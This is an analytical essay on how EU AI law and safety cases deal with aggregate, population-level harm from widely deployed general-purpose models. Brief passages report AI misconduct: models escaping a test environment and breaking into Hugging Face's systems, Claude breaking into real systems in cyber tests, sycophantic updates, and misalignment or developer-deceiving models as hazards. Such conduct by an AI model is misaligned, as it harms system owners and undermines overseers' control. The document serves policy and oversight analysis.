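Measure 3.5 of the Code requires providers to monitor their models after release, including in any of their own applications that use the models. For applications that other companies run, the Code only requires the monitoring as a whole to be appropriate. It gives 11 examples of methods to consider, such as collecting user feedback, watching public forums, working with outside researchers and analysing prompts and outputs in ways that protect privacy.

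If the fictional model's provider ran one of the 5,000 applications itself, the specific requirement would cover 20,000 of the 100 million daily conversations. The provider could add a feedback form and a weekly search of social media, and argue that it had monitored the rest. The requirement covers a much larger share of conversations for a company like OpenAI, whose own chatbot has over a billion users.

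A stricter rule would have been difficult to write, given the technical, contractual and legal limits on what providers can see. But the Code could have required something short of monitoring every conversation, such as a small random sample of conversations from large deployers or a count of requests by sector.

The AI Office may still be able to ask a provider to study the applications that other companies build on its model. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which here is to find out whether a risk has become unacceptable. A provider that earned most of its revenue from other companies' applications would struggle to explain how it could find that out by studying only its own.

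### Two equally persuasive models

The Code's method for deciding whether a risk is acceptable also gives reach a minor role. Under Measure 4.1, a provider defines tiers for each of the four risks it must always assess, and then determines which tier its model has reached. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities, and may add other measures, such as an estimate of the total risk.

In the earlier election example, a chatbot's conversations with 100 million people gained a candidate 50,000 votes. An equally persuasive model with a million users would gain 500 votes. If the providers define their tiers only by capabilities, both models are in the same tier.

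A provider can also skip some testing and publication for a new model by treating it as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, raise no materially different scenario for harm, and have no known differences in design that would materially increase the risk. A model about to reach ten times as many people could meet all three conditions. Only a fourth condition could then disqualify it, which is that the provider must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

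The emphasis on capabilities has advantages. Testers can measure a capability before release, when the provider can still hold the model back, but the number of users is known only after release. Capability is also a reasonable guide to the danger of a biological weapon, because one user may be enough to cause a disaster. The effect of manipulating a population, however, depends on how many people are exposed as well as how persuasive the model is.

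The Code requires a provider to justify accepting the overall risk, with a margin for uncertainty. It allows the provider to multiply its estimate of how persuasive the model is by the number of people exposed, and a careful provider would do so, but a less careful one could rely on the persuasion test alone.

### What deployers have to report back

To make that estimate, a model provider needs information from the companies that build on its model, but the Act mostly requires the provider to inform those companies. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the provider must tell them, including what tasks the model is for, which uses are forbidden, how to integrate it and where its training data came from. The companies have no matching duty to tell the provider how many people use their products or what happens to those people.

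From December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems start to apply, Article 26 of the Act will require a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the system's provider. The provider is the company that built the system, such as a recruitment tool, not the company that developed the model inside it. The Act's wording on routine monitoring is weaker. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, the Act requires the system's provider to collect data that deployers "may" supply.

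| From | To | What has to be reported or supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Company that builds an application | Technical documentation and permitted uses |
| User of a high-risk system at work | Company that built the system | Serious incidents, from December 2027 |
| Company that built a high-risk system | National authority | Serious incidents, from December 2027 |
| Company that builds an application | Model provider | Nothing in general |
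| Model provider | AI Office | Serious incidents, safety framework and model report |

The Code addresses the gap by requiring model providers to tell downstream companies and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. Its preamble also encourages agreements to share information. But downstream companies haven't signed the Code, and a company that has just harmed its customers may not want to tell the model provider.

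Under the Code, a provider must tell the AI Office on request how its model fits into other AI systems, but only "insofar as" it is aware of this. A provider that asks its customers few questions therefore has less to explain.

Model providers could solve much of this problem by contract. They already make customers accept rules on use, and could also require large deployers to report their numbers of users and complaints each quarter. The AI Act doesn't prevent this, but if only one provider required these reports, it might lose customers to its competitors.

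The Code assigns responsibility for systemic risk in detail, but only within the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing the risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that management, and checking that it works. A board committee might take the first role and the head of research the second. Deployers have none of these roles, so the provider must manage risks that partly depend on decisions by companies it doesn't control.

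### Many incidents that aren't serious

A provider has to report an incident when it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or certain other grave outcomes. The deadlines under the Code run from two days for infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. They start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If the incident involves another company's application, that could be months later or never.

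Under the EU rules, as under California's SB 53, a thousand minor harms a day would not trigger a report if no single one was serious enough. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared the two sets of rules and found that neither combines related incidents that fall below the threshold or requires companies to report near misses.

Under the Code, when a serious incident occurs, a provider must report any patterns it has found that are connected to the incident, which can include aggregate data on near misses. Near misses can also require the provider to update its model report. But a pattern of small harms that never leads to a serious incident doesn't trigger an incident report, and it may not appear in the model report either if the provider considers the risk non-systemic.

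### Published assessments of manipulation

Outsiders can read only part of what providers tell the AI Office. The Office receives frameworks and model reports almost unredacted, but a signatory has to publish summaries of them only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive details.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included harmful manipulation since September 2025. The threshold for this risk is whether a model is capable enough that someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Persuasion experiments can test for this, but they can't show how many people the model would influence in ordinary use.

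In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. But three months later it agreed to sign the Code, which requires signatories to assess the risk of manipulation.

Sharma and colleagues' disempowerment rates and OpenAI's mental-health figures are the published evidence that comes closest to measuring aggregate harm. They were not part of either framework, and they do not cover political manipulation. A provider could use the same methods in a model report, and if it already had such figures but left them out, the AI Office could ask why.

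### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It regards these powers as a fallback and calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". It had held such discussions for a year before it gained any enforcement powers.

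The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the providers' answers, so the requests may improve only the Office's knowledge of aggregate harm.

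The Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. The evaluators also have more dramatic problems to deal with, so they may have to put off work on slow harms that nobody has yet measured. In the week before Stan's article, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

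Responsibility for enforcing the Act's other rules is more divided. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the bans on harmful practices, including some kinds of manipulation, when the same company provides both the model and the application, or when the AI is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. National authorities are responsible for most other applications. If a shared model made 27 applications manipulative, each in a different country, each authority could end up investigating only one of them.

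Complaints might help the Office notice such a pattern, but few of the people affected can complain about a model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build AI systems on someone else's model and believe the model's provider has broken its duties. They must identify themselves and explain the alleged breach, with evidence where possible. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may still hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace.

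Such a company can also document harm only in its own application, so the Office could discover a wider pattern only if many companies complained or the Office asked them.

Members of the public have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes complaints about the duties of model providers. An insurer that only uses a chatbot built by another company can't use the downstream channel either. Staff and others who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool. They may be the most likely source of evidence that a provider has measured a widespread harm and not disclosed it.

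### A duty that begins with the number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) focuses more on population-level harm. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes what Article 34 requires of them. Every year they must assess the spread of illegal content through their services and the services' effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and well-being. They must also assess any new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find.

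This duty can apply to platforms that use only simple technology, and to harms that such technology can cause. If a simple ranking rule made millions of teenagers slightly more anxious, the platform would have to consider that effect.

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| What the duty covers | A model, including its use by other companies | One platform or search engine |
| Usual trigger | Training compute | 45 million monthly users in the EU |
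| Link to advanced capabilities | Part of the definition of systemic risk | Not needed |
| What the company publishes | Summaries, where necessary | Risk assessments and audit reports |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent evaluators of the model, with exceptions | A yearly independent audit, and data for approved researchers |

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the threshold for designation (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so it hasn't yet had to complete a risk assessment.

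It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. Many conversations involve no search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would bring it into the assessment. If OpenAI successfully argued otherwise, it could leave out conversations in which someone confided in the chatbot for months without asking it to look anything up.

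The designation also gives outsiders a way to check OpenAI's account. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks or the company's attempts to reduce them. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Other researchers are entitled only to publicly accessible data, which will be less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network because most chatbot conversations are private.

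Experience with the DSA suggests that requiring companies to assess harm to society doesn't guarantee that they will measure it. Civil-society groups complained that the first platform reports, published in late 2024, contained too little data to show whether the companies' safeguards worked and too little discussion of how the platforms' design contributed to harm. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules, not for a poor risk assessment.

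The DSA also applies to each service separately. Suppose the fictional model's 5,000 applications each had 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Together they would have 250 million users, less any overlap, but each would be far below the threshold. ChatGPT's DSA assessment likewise won't cover the products that other companies have built on OpenAI's models. Of the two laws, only the AI Act makes OpenAI responsible for the combined effect of those products.

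The two laws could weaken each other. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that when a company builds a model into a platform or search engine that the DSA covers, regulators should presume that the company has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless someone identifies a significant systemic risk that the DSA doesn't cover. This presumption would spare OpenAI from assessing the same harm twice. But if OpenAI assessed only ChatGPT's search function under the DSA, and the AI Office accepted that assessment for ChatGPT as a whole, neither law would have made anyone assess the risks of conversations that don't use search.

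## Whether a safety case can argue about population-level harm

The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to justify accepting a model's overall risk, but leaves them largely free to choose how. A safety case is the most demanding form the justification could take, because its author has to set out the whole argument, including the reasons to doubt it.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case for, say, a hospital tool that drafts discharge letters starts with a claim that the tool is acceptably safe and a context, which specifies the wards, staff and model version the claim covers. A strategy divides the claim into smaller ones, perhaps one for each way a letter could be wrong, until each is small enough to support with evidence. Engineers also look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, nurses might stop reading the drafts carefully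 once they find that most are right.

Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation, according to figures that Feakins and colleagues cite. The notation separates argument from evidence, because readers need an argument for why a test result supports a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between.

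Some risk always remains, and the duty holder has to decide whether to accept it. In Britain, the usual test is whether reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

A claim about all of the fictional model's applications would need the same parts.

| Part | One hospital tool | All 5,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The tool is acceptably safe for drafting discharge letters | Serious events across all applications stay below an agreed number a year |
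| Context | Certain wards, with nurses who check each letter | Every application, including those that launch next month |
| Strategy | Consider each way a letter could be wrong | Consider accumulated harm, shared faults and dispersed misuse |
| Evidence | Tests on past cases, and nurses' corrections | Usage samples, experiments, incident reports and tests of the model |
| Possible defeater | Nurses stop checking | Harm is more common in the use that nobody can examine |

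It isn't obvious whose safety case should contain a claim about population-level harm. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish upstream safety work, which tests a model's general abilities, from downstream work, which assesses a finished system where people use it. They sketch a modular safety case that joins the two. One module contains the argument that the general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities are under control. Others cover the model as adapted for a particular use and the system around it, such as a vehicle. An ethical argument at the top weighs the risks against the benefits. Habli has since developed this structure with other colleagues as the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument.

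In McDermid and colleagues' sketch, the model's module covers capabilities and the system's module covers one system, so no module adds up the harm from all the systems. Feakins and colleagues' worked example has the same gap. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe, and the two hazards under that claim are help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its developers.

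### Why 5,000 sound cases are not enough

Suppose each of the 5,000 deployers proves that its application causes at most one serious event, such as a death, every ten years. A regulator might reasonably approve them all. Together, the applications could cause 500 serious events a year without any deployer exceeding its limit.

If every application keeps its average rate of harm within a limit, the average total rate can't exceed the sum of the limits, even if failures are correlated. But someone has to choose limits whose sum is tolerable, and a deployer can't do that without knowing how many other applications exist. If the number of applications grows from 5,000 to 10,000, each one's equal share of a fixed total halves. A safety case that was sound last year may therefore allow too much harm now, even though the application hasn't changed.

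Some harm also falls outside every application's safety case. If someone divides a fraud among 20 applications, each deployer can truthfully report that nothing went wrong in its own application.

The safety cases may also depend on a model that none of them assures, as in the RobotCorp example. If the model turns out to invent drug doses, every case that assumed otherwise fails at the same time.

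### A budget of 100 serious events a year

Suppose society tolerates 100 serious events a year from all the applications together. Divided equally, this gives each application 0.02 events a year, or one every 50 years. If events occur independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−0.02t). An observer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is lower needs an event-free record long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

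e^(−0.02t) = 0.05, so t ≈ 150 years

A single application would have to run for 150 years without a serious event, far longer than any version of a model stays in use. But 5,000 applications accumulate 150 application-years in about 11 days, so someone who could pool their records would have an answer by then.

The pooled test is hard to pass. A model that caused 50 events a year, half the budget, would have a 22% chance of going 11 days without one. A longer record is fairer, because a full year with 83 or fewer events would support the same claim with the same confidence.

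The test also assumes that somebody notices every event. If the observer learns of only 6% of events, as in the median study of drug side effects, the event-free record has to last about six months.

An observer can learn only about the average application, even from a perfect record. If one application caused 90 events a year and the other 4,999 caused none, the total would be within the budget, but that application would cause 4,500 times its share. An observer who sees one application go 11 days without an event can conclude only that it causes fewer than 100 events a year, which is the whole budget.

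Correlated failures weaken the argument more. Suppose all serious events come from a shared fault that strikes every application on the same day and causes one event in each. If this happens once in 50 years, the 5,000 events average 100 a year and use up the budget. Eleven days without an event would be almost certain whether the fault was that common or ten times rarer. Showing with 95% confidence that it strikes less than once in 50 years would take 150 years without it, so pooling saves no time. With a correlation of 0.1, the variance formula given earlier suggests that 5,000 applications are roughly as informative as ten, and the wait is about 15 years.

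An aggregate safety case would need a limit on harm for the worst day as well as for the average year, because a tolerable average can include one disastrous day. Evidence that harm stays within one limit does little to show that it stays within the other.

### Leaving the total to public policy

Perhaps no safety case should cover population-level harm. A carmaker has to show that its car is safe to drive, but not that the country has a tolerable number of road deaths, which also depends on speed limits, drink-driving laws and the design of junctions. Governments count the deaths and change the rules. The effect of chatbots on loneliness or elections also depends on many things that AI companies don't control. Requiring a company to argue about these effects could produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a document satisfies a procedure without making anyone safer.

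Engineers have practical reasons for limiting a safety case to one setting. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and a factory. One of them advised on an electric car motor whose makers wanted to analyse it separately from any particular car. Some car designs used one motor for the rear axle and others used one for each wheel, and analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car. A general-purpose AI model has many more possible uses than a motor.

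Policymakers can address much accumulated harm without the provider's records. Researchers can measure persuasion in experiments and survey people about suicidal thoughts. Fraud victims' reports to the police give a partial count of the damage from dispersed misuse, even if nobody finds the requests behind it.

The comparison with cars is less convincing for a shared fault. Some carmakers can now change the software in every car they have sold, and regulators hold them responsible if an update is faulty. Traditional safety engineers also look for common causes, such as a flood that disables several safeguards at once, and for what McDermid and colleagues call particular risks, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines. The model is a component that one company controls, so that company can reasonably be asked to argue about what happens when the model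 fails everywhere.

Someone would still have to watch for failures that cross industries. McDermid and colleagues note that a shipping regulator has neither the legal power nor the staff to consider risks outside shipping. They suggest that national AI regulators take on the wider risks, such as booking systems for every kind of transport failing together.

AI safety cases exclude many smaller harms by definition. Feakins and colleagues describe an influential framework that covers only catastrophes, which it defines as causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a flaw in a model becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that scale, and who decides. The definition also leaves unclear whether it counts as a catastrophe when a model contributes to 2,000 deaths, each in a separate, unrelated conversation.

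### An argument from the provider's total usage

The provider is the obvious candidate to make the argument, because it has the largest count of conversations and can change the model for everyone. Deployers are too numerous for a regulator to supervise closely. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* makes a similar point about companies that modify someone else's model. It argues that rules for the original developers will probably be necessary, but allows for direct rules where a downstream company could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

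Most experts also consider the provider highly responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds of the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. For nearly every risk, the median expert rated the responsibility of general-purpose developers at 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. Experts considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, but gave them at most moderate responsibility.

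These ratings are a weak guide to who should write the safety case. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, but collected a single score for it, so a 5 could mean that developers ought to act or that only they can. They also didn't ask which measures would work. Their severity scale may suit sudden disasters better than slow harms. Overreliance on AI came 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth among the risks experts were most worried about.

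A provider can make a strong argument about accumulated harm that is visible in conversations. It can sample its traffic, estimate the rate of harm and multiply by the total number of conversations. But it also needs evidence about the traffic it can't examine, because otherwise the upper limit on the overall rate is very high. To argue about changes in opinion or loss of skills, the provider needs experiments and surveys, which a university could also run.

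For very rare events, McDermid and colleagues suggest setting targets for how often safeguards have to act, so that a developer doesn't have to wait for a disaster to get evidence. Suppose people make 10,000 dangerous requests, and each of two safeguards misses one request in 100. If the safeguards fail independently, 100 requests get past the first and one gets past both. The provider can measure the 100 without anyone coming to harm. But if both safeguards use the same model and have the same blind spot, all 100 could get past both. McDermid and colleagues warn that fine-tuned versions of one model may share its limitations.

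A usage record can't establish that a shared fault is rare, as the 150-year wait shows. The provider would do better to base its argument on how it releases updates. If it first uses an update in only 1% of conversations for a day, a fault that would have caused 5,000 events causes about 50. This limits harm from faults that appear promptly, but not from one that appears only when an unusual event in the news makes millions of people ask the same question.

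The provider's argument is weakest for dispersed misuse, because finding no suspicious groups among its own accounts is poor evidence that none exist.

### Linked cases with caps and reports

The modules that McDermid and colleagues describe suggest a way to divide the work. The provider and each deployer could write their own safety cases, each relying on guarantees from the other. Deployers might accept a limit on what their applications can do and agree to report serious events within a week. The provider might promise to describe the model's known faults, give warning of updates and add up the deployers' reports.

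Limits on actions are the most attractive part of this because they work however strongly failures are correlated. If each of the 5,000 applications can take at most ten irreversible actions a day without a person's approval, such as sending a payment, they can take at most 50,000 in total, even if the model fails in all of them at once. Calculating this limit doesn't require estimating the correlation or waiting 150 years. However, the total could be much higher if staff approve everything they are shown, and limits on actions don't prevent harm from bad advice.

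The reports would support the provider's argument only if deployers sent them even when they had nothing to report. Otherwise the provider couldn't tell a deployer with no serious events from one that had stopped looking. If 500 of the 5,000 deployers sent nothing, the provider wouldn't know how much the missing reports biased its record, and a claim about the total would again depend on what happened at those 500.

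The parties would also need a common way to describe failures. McDermid and colleagues propose adapting HAZOP, a method from chemical engineering that uses prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". A hospital applying these prompts to the discharge letters might ask what happens if the model leaves out a drug, adds one the patient doesn't take, states too high a dose or names the wrong medicine. The provider could supply evidence on how often the model omits items from a long document, and the hospital could work out which omissions are dangerous.

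Neumann and Singh give reasons to doubt that the cases would fit together so easily. They compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, in which a bad taste may come from combining ingredients that were fine separately. Auditors usually test either the model or the finished application. Testing the model misses whatever deployers add to it, and testing the application may reveal a failure without showing which components caused it. AI agents make this worse because they can choose their tools as they work, so the components that a guarantee covers may change from task to task.

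One response is to guarantee the behavior of the finished application rather than its components. A limit on payments still holds if the agent switches tools, as long as the agent doesn't control the limit. But nobody can make private users of a downloaded model give such guarantees. A deployer also can't promise to keep its contribution to a slight political lean below some level, because it can't measure that contribution. And in a fraud spread across many applications, every deployer could keep its promises and still report nothing.

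### Watching instead of arguing

Another view is that nobody can predict the combined effects of 5,000 applications, so effort would be better spent on finding harm quickly and stopping it. Doctors accept medicines whose rarest side effects no trial could have detected, partly because regulators keep monitoring these medicines and can withdraw them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, similarly thinks that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of writing safety cases.

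Surveillance can keep harm within the budget only if faults are found and stopped quickly enough. A shared fault that causes 20 serious events a day would use up the year's budget of 100 in five days, roughly as long as the flattering ChatGPT update lasted. Stopping the fault after one day would leave 80 events in the budget, but if it took a month to find, it would cause 600.

Surveillance is best at detecting changes. If a harm has been present since the model's release, the observer has no earlier rate to compare it with, so the harm may be large without ever setting off an alarm. Surveillance can shorten the harm from a shared fault but can't prevent it from starting. It is more promising for dispersed misuse, provided the observer has account details and can combine several providers' records.

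Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that engineers are supposed to collect evidence of risk throughout a system's life and organise it in the safety case. Monitoring also has to be justified. Anyone who relies on it must show that it would detect harm in time, and that somebody has the power to withdraw the model and would use it. They can therefore use monitoring instead of predicting that harm will be low, but they must then argue, with evidence, that harm won't last.

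### What the provider's records add

The approaches can work together, but they draw on different evidence.

| Approach | Accumulated harm | Shared faults | Dispersed misuse | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Finds large effects on health or opinion | Leaves nobody responsible for testing | Counts some victims | Surveys, experiments and public statistics |
| Provider's case | Good where harm shows in the text | Depends on testing and gradual releases | Finds links between its own accounts | The provider's records |
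| Linked cases | Good for events that deployers can count | Limits the worst day | Little help | Deployers' reports, and a list of deployers |
| Surveillance | Finds changes, but may miss constant harm | Shortens the failure | Fair, if providers combine records | Usage records for speed, hospital or insurance records for outcomes |

Outside researchers can make some estimates without the provider's help. For example, a university could estimate how far chatbots' ordinary answers shift votes by measuring the effect per person in a randomised experiment and taking the number of people exposed from a public survey. The provider could improve the estimate by showing what its model told people.

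Outsiders need the provider's records much more when they want to estimate how often a rare fault appears in conversations, or to find out whether the same people control many accounts. They then have to decide how much of what the provider tells them to believe.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

The best recent test of this question concerns misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) rather than aggregate harm. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out eight numbered claims, two with sub-claims, to support the company's view that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. It also lists the argument's limitations, so it resembles a safety case more than most of what AI companies publish.

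Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight, and their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

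More access doesn't necessarily let outsiders share more evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Usage data would raise the same problem, since a breakdown of conversations by subject would interest competitors.

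Reviews of this kind can still change the conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

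A provider can also overlook what is in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered the missing set while preparing records for METR. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. These transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests and training runs, which should be easier to search than customers' conversations under dozens of different contracts.

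Safeguards can also be missing from part of a provider's traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the August report, that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months. A safety case that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong throughout that time. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, which counts in its favour, but an outsider could hardly have found it.

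Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's numbered claims are structured, but several use phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which later events could hardly contradict. A claim that serious events will stay below 100 a year would be easier to prove wrong.

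Safety engineers disagree about whether critics should write a "risk case" to compete with the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues see merit in having a team of critics present one to the regulator alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Habli co-wrote both papers. Risk cases have an advantage for aggregate harm because critics could bring evidence the provider lacks, such as hospital records.

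Outsiders could check some aggregate claims more directly than claims about misalignment, by repeating the provider's count. Suppose a provider says a visible harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. If a reviewer draws 30,000 conversations at random from all the traffic and finds no cases, the claim holds with 95% confidence. Ten people reading 200 conversations a day each would finish in 15 days. But the budget of 100 serious events a year allows only one event per 365 million conversations with the fictional model. Checking that rate the same way would take more than a billion conversations, so a reviewer would have to start from reports of the events.
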